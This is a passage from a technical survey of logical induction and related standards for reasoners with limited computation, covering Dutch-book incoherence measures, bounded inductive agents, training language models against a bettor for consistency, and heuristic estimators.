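The critic answered that any practical success would then be due to the order of the traders, not to the criterion. This seems right, since an order that puts a trillion useless traders first satisfies the criterion equally well. A standard for beliefs at a given time would have to include a limit on each trader's gains, and the choice of limits would matter as much as the choice of trader class.

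### Which worlds count

A trader exploits a market only if its losses are bounded in every plausible world, so the criterion doesn't force the price of a true but unprovable sentence up to $1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that the price of this claim settles at 80 cents. A trader who buys a share every day doesn't exploit the market, because it loses 80 cents a day in the worlds where the claim is false, and these worlds always remain plausible.

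Inexploitability does not require a price above 80% for the consistency of arithmetic, because the deductive process will never publish a proof that settles the bet. Most mathematicians are far more confident than that, and one might expect a good reasoner to agree with them. But a standard that required a higher price would have to use information beyond the published theorems, or a stronger set of axioms.

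The definition also counts gains in plausible worlds that may not be the real one. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows a strange consequence of this, which is that a list of prices that never changes cannot satisfy the definition. The argument uses an endless sequence of bits about which the axioms imply nothing. For each m, exactly one of the 2^m sentences of the form "the first m bits are …" is true. If their prices did not add up to $1, a trader could profit from the difference every day. So at least one of the sentences costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars.

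| Number of bits | Sentences | Cheapest price is at most | Shares that $1 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 cents | at least 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 cents | at least 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1 cents | at least 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 0.0001 cents | at least about 1 million |

A trader goes through these sentences in order, each day selling the shares it bought the day before and buying $1 worth of the next sentence. Since prices never change, it gets its dollar back each time and never risks more than $1. When it buys the cheapest 20-bit sentence, its shares are worth about a million dollars in the worlds where that sentence is true. Longer sentences make this possible gain grow without bound, so the trader exploits the constant prices.

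A logical inductor's limiting prices are also a constant list, so a reasoner that used them from the first day would be exploitable, even though the inductor's daily prices are not. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* tentatively concludes that the criterion is too strong, since it seems to restrict how prices move towards their limits rather than what the limits are.

The post suggests two ways to weaken it. One is to ignore gains that are unlimited only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The trader above gains without limit in a world where each further bit takes whichever value was cheaper to bet on, and if the prices are an inductor's final prices, no program can list that world's bits. The other is to require that a trader's net worth grow towards infinity. This trader's does not, because it is down $1 on most days and only occasionally has a very valuable holding.

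A reply to the post sketches why the second change would not protect constant prices from exploitation. A trader can look for longer and longer conjunctions, "φ_1", "φ_1 and φ_2" and so on, such that a share of the nth costs at most 2^(−n) dollars. It spends 2^(−n) dollars on the nth, which buys at least one share. The trader spends at most $1 in total, but in a world where all the sentences are true, its shares are worth more than any finite amount.

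Later unpublished work introduced a weaker criterion, called *weak logical induction*, that does allow constant prices. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on proving the main result. As a collaborator recalls it, if a rule sets prices from what a deductive process has published so far, and meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, then it also meets the original one. The collaborator adds that the theorem may need further technical assumptions.

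If the result is correct, the weaker criterion admits new markets only when they are tailored to particular deductive processes. A constant list of prices can suit one set of axioms, but it cannot also suit a set that disproves some of the sentences that the first set proves. A general learning method has to work for both. The apparent excess strength of the original criterion would then do little harm, but the theorem has only been reported, without a published proof.

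The result also suggests that the original definition is too permissive in another way, because it tests a market against only one deductive process. Suppose the process publishes readings from a sensor. A market could pass because its programmer knew the readings in advance, even if it could not learn from any others. LIA avoids this defect because the same algorithm works for every deductive process.

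### Safe prices and accurate prices

Someone who is certain that every toss of a fair coin will land heads can still obey the laws of probability. No Dutch book works against this person, because it is logically possible that every toss will land heads. Beliefs can therefore be safe from Dutch books and still be very inaccurate.

Logical induction does better because its bets are repeated and settled. Suppose a market prices "heads" at $1 every day, and the deductive process publishes the result of each toss. A trader can sell one share a day, losing nothing when the coin lands heads and gaining $1 when it lands tails. If tails kept coming up, the market would lose without limit. Traders can force prices towards observed frequencies if they see results, and towards the truth if they can write down theorems.

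But the criterion does not require accuracy beyond what its traders can enforce. One logical inductor may price every possible value of a remote digit of π at 10 cents, while another, with much more computing time, prices the right value near $1. Both satisfy the criterion, which gives no reason to rank the second higher, although anyone who judges beliefs by their distance from the truth would do so.

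### What to think about

Leonard Savage's complaint about the remote digit of π was partly about the effort of computing it. A sensible person weighs that effort against the prize and often decides to guess. The logical induction criterion provides no way to make this comparison, because it depends only on a market's prices and not on how much computation produced them. A market that takes a billion times longer than another to produce the same prices is just as good by this standard.

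The criterion also does not allow a reasoner to favour the questions that matter. An engineer may need to know by tomorrow whether a particular program will halt, but a logical inductor spreads its effort over whatever its traders trade. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about", and they leave this as an open problem about decisions, separate from the problem of learning from proofs.

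One could treat a logical inductor as a tool inside a larger reasoner that decides when to consult it and for how long. The larger reasoner would then need to estimate how much another day of computation would improve a given price. These estimates would have to be uncertain, because no program can compute, for each theorem, a deadline by which its price will be close to $1.

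## Other standards for reasoners with limited computation

### Agents that test promises

The logical induction criterion applies to probabilities and doesn't specify how to act on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion for choices. Each day, an agent faces a finite list of options, picks one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between $0 and $1. *Hypotheses* take the place of traders. Each day, a hypothesis recommends one option and promises a reward for choosing it.

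An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a set H of hypotheses if its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run, and if tests give it good reason to reject any hypothesis in H that keeps promising more than the agent estimates. The agent tests a hypothesis by choosing what the hypothesis recommends, and the hypothesis's record is the total reward from these tests minus the total it promised. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, its record on those days must fall without limit.

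Suppose that on day t the agent can take either x_t dollars for certain or a ticket that pays $1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1. These digits look like fair coin tosses to the agent. One hypothesis always recommends the certain sum and promises exactly x_t. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some day on the agent's estimate is at least x_t. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. The ticket pays 50 cents on average, so this hypothesis's record grows by about a cent per test, and the agent cannot keep rejecting it either. Hypotheses that promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on raise the estimate towards 50 cents.

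The agent's estimate therefore ends up close to the larger of x_t and 50 cents, or above it. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking the ticket on nearly all days when x_t is below 50 cents and the certain sum on nearly all days when x_t is above.

Without the promises, an agent could test its hypotheses on unrepresentative days. Suppose it can choose between 30 and 50 cents on odd days and between 60 and 90 cents on even days. One policy always takes the larger sum. Another does so on odd days but takes the smaller sum on even days. If the agent tries the better policy only on odd days and the worse one only on even days, the better policy earns 50 cents a day and the worse one 60. But the better policy can promise 90 cents on even days. It would keep that promise, so the agent cannot go on rejecting the policy.

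Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general guarantees when H contains all hypotheses that run within a given time limit. If such a hypothesis can always identify an option with a reward of at least L_t, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average of L_t. If an option's rewards look random with mean μ_t, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average of μ_t. The rewards must look random even under selection rules with as much computing time as the agent, because the agent decides when to test.

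The criterion also handles options defined in terms of the agent's own program. Suppose the agent can take either 50 cents or a box that contains $1 if the agent's program takes the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. As with a liar sentence, an agent that tries to work out the box's value first and then choose the better option can't reach a consistent answer. Learning theorists often judge a method by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned. Here the regret is 50 cents whatever the agent does. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 50 cents, because a hypothesis that recommends this always predicts the reward correctly.

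Low regret can even require low earnings. In another example, option A pays 25 + 50p cents, where p is the probability that the agent chooses A, and option B pays 25p cents more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 75 cents and has a regret of 25 cents, while one that always chooses B has no regret but earns only 25 cents.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets the criterion by holding an auction each day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the resulting reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so one that did badly can bid again. The total allowance per day shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating rewards on average.

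This agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If they run in linear time, the agent can run in about t·g(t) steps on day t, where g is any easily computed function that grows without limit, such as log t. Some extra time is necessary because a hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice could promise $1 for an option the agent doesn't choose every day, and the agent would never test it. For logical inductors, nobody has shown that so little extra time is enough. The agent's auction only has to find the highest bid, while LIA has to search for prices that balance orders on many sentences at once.

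The criterion still depends on the choice of H, which Oesterheld and colleagues say could be anything from all three-layer neural networks to all programs of up to 8 megabytes. Their construction, like LIA, requires a program that lists the hypotheses. Meeting the criterion doesn't make an agent's beliefs coherent, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether meeting a modified version would.

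Because each agent decides when to test a hypothesis, two such agents can cooperate in a game where each would earn more by defecting. Suppose two players get 60 cents each if both cooperate and 20 cents each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1 and the other nothing. The agents can reject a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 90 cents if they cooperate on most days and test it only on rare days when the other player also defects. Each test then pays 20 cents, so the hypothesis's record falls by the missing 70 cents. The criterion permits this cooperation but does not require it, since Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents meeting the criterion can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can secure alone, which here is 20 cents.

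Oesterheld and colleagues report that choosing the option with the highest expected reward, calculated from a logical inductor's prices, fails because it requires claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They conjecture that adding random choices would make it possible to build their agents from logical inductors.

### How much a bookie can win per share

The logical induction criterion concerns only the long run, as does the criterion for boundedly rational inductive agents, so a reasoner's prices on a single day can never violate it. Measures of *incoherence* can be applied to one day's prices. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed such measures in the early 2000s by scaling the loss in a Dutch book by the size of the bets.

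If someone prices φ at 70 cents and its negation at 50 cents, a bookie can sell them one share of each and be sure of gaining 20 cents. If they bought a thousand shares of each, they would lose $200, although their prices would be no worse. Dividing by the number of shares gives 10 cents in both cases. In general, if q(φ) and q(¬φ) are the two prices, the guaranteed loss per share is

|q(φ) + q(¬φ) − 1| / 2.

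Ten cents is also how far the prices are from being coherent. Lowering both by 10 cents, to 60 and 40 cents, makes them add up to $1, and no smaller change to each would be enough. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* restates a known theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, the most a bookie can be sure of winning per share equals the smallest amount each price must be allowed to move to make the prices coherent.

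Other scales give different figures for the same prices. The guaranteed loss is 17% of the most the buyer could lose on the two bets taken separately ($1.20), and 25% of the most the bookie could lose on them (80 cents). The philosopher Julia Staffel argues for measuring the overall incoherence of a person's beliefs. If someone makes the same mistake about ten unrelated sentences, the loss per share is still 10 cents, but the total loss rises from 20 cents to $2 if the bookie may trade one share of each sentence and one of its negation.

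A market that sets every price to zero on day 23 does badly on these measures, though it can still satisfy the logical induction criterion. The market is then guaranteed to lose 50 cents per share on a sentence and its negation, the most possible for such a pair.

However, the measures treat sensible ignorance of a logical fact as nearly as bad as certainty in a falsehood. Suppose a reasoner prices each of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π at 10 cents. Only one value is consistent with arithmetic, so a bookie who knows it can gain 90 cents per share. If the reasoner were certain of a wrong value, the bookie could gain $1 per share.

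Limiting the logical relations that the bookie may use avoids this. If the bookie may use only the fact that the digit has exactly one value, the ten prices of 10 cents are fully coherent. But then the measure depends on which relations are permitted, much as logical induction depends on the choice of traders. Even allowing just all the relations expressible with the connectives would take a lot of computation, because checking whether a set of prices is fully coherent in this sense is NP-complete.

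### Distance from the truth

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended the laws of probability by judging beliefs on their *accuracy*, or how close they come to the truth, instead of using bets. One common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Probabilities for φ and its negation | Score if φ is true | Score if φ is false |
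|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent probabilities in the second row do better whether or not φ is true. Every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent rival that beats it in this way, and no coherent set has one. This explains what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs even when there is no bookie around.

The Brier score also separates ignorance from error better than the bookie's gain per share does. A reasoner who assigns 10% to each possible value of a remote digit of π scores 0.9, compared with 0 for certainty in the right value and 2 for certainty in a wrong one. The score therefore ranks an inductor that learns the digit above one that stays at 10%, but a reasoner who doesn't know the digit cannot use the score as a guide.

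Like the Dutch book argument, Joyce's argument requires logical omniscience, because certainty in a theorem is more accurate than any other probability in every logically possible world. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, building on Hacking's proposal, counts only the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out. Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π hasn't ruled out either an even or an odd digit, so they may assign a probability of 50% to its being even. Pettigrew holds that an ideal reasoner without computational limits should still be logically omniscient.

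Pettigrew's proposal replaces the choice of bettors with a choice of worlds, which resemble the plausible worlds of logical induction. A person who has reasoned less has more worlds left and so has to meet fewer requirements. Pettigrew therefore needs a further account of when such ignorance is irrational. Avoiding beatable beliefs also doesn't require learning from patterns. Someone who hasn't computed a digit is allowed to be 99% sure that it is a 3, because it is a 3 in some of their remaining worlds.

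A limited reasoner can still benefit from repairing only some of its inconsistencies. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* shows this by extending an earlier theorem. Simple constraints, such as that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 100%, can together leave a closed, convex region of permissible probabilities. If a reasoner's probabilities lie outside any such region, moving them to the nearest point in it, measured by squared distance, improves their Brier score in every possible world.

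### Training language models against a bettor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, published in September 2026, combines the bookie and the Brier score in experiments on language models. It limits how many sentences bettors can combine, rather than how long they can compute. A bettor in the class T_k may trade at most k sentences at once, and one of a fixed list of logical rules must relate the sentences. T_2 includes bets on a sentence and its negation, or on two phrasings of the same claim. T_3 adds rules such as "if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C". The paper defines a model's degree of understanding by how little a bettor in T_k can be sure of winning from it.

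A larger class of bettors can find errors that a smaller one cannot. Suppose a model prices φ and ψ at 60 cents each and "φ and ψ" at 10 cents, and prices all negations correctly. Any two of these prices are consistent. But a bettor who can use three sentences can sell φ, sell ψ and buy "φ and ψ", taking in $1.10. The bettor then owes at most $1, whichever sentences are true, so it gains at least 10 cents. For any fixed k, one can check all bets that use at most k sentences in polynomial time.

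The first experiments measured four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" answers. The plan was to abandon the project if every model's median guaranteed gain was below 5 cents per share, and the highest was 2.4 cents. A later breakdown of the results showed larger errors when the same question came in two formats, one in Russian and one in English. The average gain from the difference was 15 cents per share for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 cents for the 7-billion-parameter model.

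A theorem in the paper gives one reason to expect such differences. Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of a model's training text. One asserts φ and wrote 60% of the formal text, while the other denies φ and wrote 60% of the informal text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give φ a probability of 60% in formal contexts and 40% in informal ones. A bettor can buy a bet that pays $1 if φ is true for 40 cents, sell the same bet for 60, and gain 20 cents whether or not φ is true. More training data won't help, because the model's predictions of the text are already perfect. The model's answers in the two formats should agree because a user's choice of format is no evidence about φ, even though style is evidence about the author.

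The main experiments trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on facts and added a penalty equal to the best T_2 bettor's guaranteed gain. In the first trial, the gain from negations fell to 0.3 cents per share, compared with 33 cents for a control model trained only on facts. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent but less accurate. A bettor can't exploit a model that gives every claim a probability of 50%, or one that is certain of a consistent set of falsehoods.

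A second trial added a Brier score on claims with known answers. The table shows the guaranteed gains, in cents per share, after each kind of training. The figures are medians for negations and means for the two formats.

| Training | Sentence and its negation | Same question in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| facts only | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| facts and Brier score | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| facts, Brier score and bettor | 0.15 | 4.1 |

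The Brier score alone more than halved the errors on negations, but only the bettor reduced the difference between formats. Models trained with the bettor got 84.8% of new factual questions right, compared with 83.2% for those trained only on facts, and eight of the ten runs stayed stable. With a different model, Phi-3.5, the bettor cut the gain from format differences from 12.5 to 6.1 cents.

Another baseline adjusted the model's answers to make them coherent, without training the model. This raised accuracy on negations from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it on paraphrases from 50.0% to 46.8%. The theorem about the Brier score does not rule out a drop in accuracy. If a true claim gets a probability of 55% in one phrasing and 35% in another, averaging gives 45% in both. The total Brier score improves from 0.625 to 0.605, but both answers are now below 50% and count as wrong.

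The exact best bettor is built with information about which sentences are logically related. A further experiment replaced it with a small neural network that had to learn these relations. The network divided its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys, which looked similar but could not guarantee a gain. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, up from about half. Training against the network reduced errors about as much as training against the exact bettor, but accuracy on questions that required chaining comparisons was lower, at 73.5%, and varied more between runs.

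When the bettor was made stronger by giving its gains about three times the weight in training, its gain from negations fell further, from 0.15 to 0.03 cents, but its gain from format differences rose from 4.1 to 5.8 cents. No experiment trained a model against a larger class such as T_3. The paper predicted that training against T_2 would not improve consistency on three-sentence rules, but errors on chains of comparisons fell from 2 cents with fact training alone to 0.15 cents with the bettor, below the untrained model's 0.36 cents. In the first trial, consistency on rules about "and" did not clearly improve.

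The 7-billion-parameter model had a median error near zero partly because it was almost certain of nearly every answer, right or wrong, so its low error was not simply a sign of greater coherence. When it was trained against the bettor with the same settings as the smaller model, its accuracy on facts fell to chance in one of four runs. A few runs with adjusted settings were stable.

The bettors in these experiments correspond to some of the simplest traders in logical induction, such as the one that profits from a difference between the prices of φ and its double negation. The bettors never profit from a proof that appears later, so the truth affects the model's prices only through training on known facts.

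### Estimates that respond to arguments

Mathematicians often become confident in a claim because of an argument that falls short of a proof. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000, that is about one pair in 85. These probabilities sum to infinity over all numbers, which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, known as twin primes. People can find this argument convincing without checking any examples.

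In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask what kind of program could evaluate such reasoning. A *heuristic estimator* takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, but it always gives an estimate and can revise it when given more arguments. By default it treats quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are related. For example, treating the primality of x and x + 1 as independent would predict infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, until someone points out that one of the two numbers must be even.

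*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

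The 2022 paper lists several properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate should be at least zero too. Repeating an argument or adding an irrelevant one should not change the estimate. These conditions are hard to satisfy together. For example, an estimator that always takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values not yet ruled out violates the first condition. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing else is known, it estimates each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the sum of the products is always 1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted.

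They regard logical induction as a theory of a different kind of reasoning. A logical inductor would not raise its price for the twin prime conjecture just because someone noticed the argument above. It would "eventually *learn* to trust these arguments" after observing that they predict well. They compare a logical inductor to a neural network that learns to judge mathematical statements, and say they want to understand what such a system learns, not how it learns. They think theories like logical induction might help set the standard for a heuristic estimator but do not provide one. The 2024 paper likewise calls a logical inductor's reasoning inductive, because it relies on methods that have worked well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator should reason deductively from the arguments supplied.

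This approach does not fix a class of critics in advance. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had looked for estimates that would seem reasonable to every observer in a large, predefined class. The 2024 paper requires an estimate to seem reasonable only given the arguments supplied, and those arguments may be able to come from a much wider range. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), makes the same comparison.

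But the estimate then depends on who supplies the arguments. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1, and half of them are +1. The initial estimate of 0 is correct. If someone supplies proofs only for the 50 positive terms, the estimate rises to 50, although every proof is valid. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that valid arguments can make even an ideal estimator's guesses worse. A trader in logical induction also chooses what to bet on, but other traders can profit from any lasting bias this causes.

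The 2024 paper proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the example with square roots, an estimator given the first proof estimates the sum at 90.5. Its prediction of what it will estimate once it also has the second proof should then be 90.5 too. Self-trust in logical induction expresses a similar idea. However, an estimator could meet the paper's requirement trivially by recognising questions about itself and repeating its current estimate.

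Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version of the requirement, in which an estimator's errors over a known distribution of problems must average zero and be uncorrelated with a given set of simpler estimates. This version again requires choosing what to test against, and it led to technical difficulties. One test case was the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks numbers so that each row and each column contributes exactly one, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible picks. Simple estimates use only the row totals, only the column totals, or only the overall total. Linear regression combines them into an estimate that passes the test. But for a 3 × 3 table containing a single 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is negative, although a table without negative numbers can't have a negative permanent. Christiano and colleagues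 concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

Later work has made progress on narrower problems. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of a simple neural network with random weights, without running any inputs through it. They track the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the values in each layer, up to a chosen limit, and ignore the rest. For networks with polynomial activation functions, n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, they prove that their method needs about n times less computation than averaging over random inputs when the required error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer and the more usual ReLU function, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient.

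*Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the matching sampling principle, a general conjecture behind this work. It holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the structure of the problem should do at least as well. Such a method has to match only random sampling, whereas a logical inductor has to avoid exploitation by every trader in a class.
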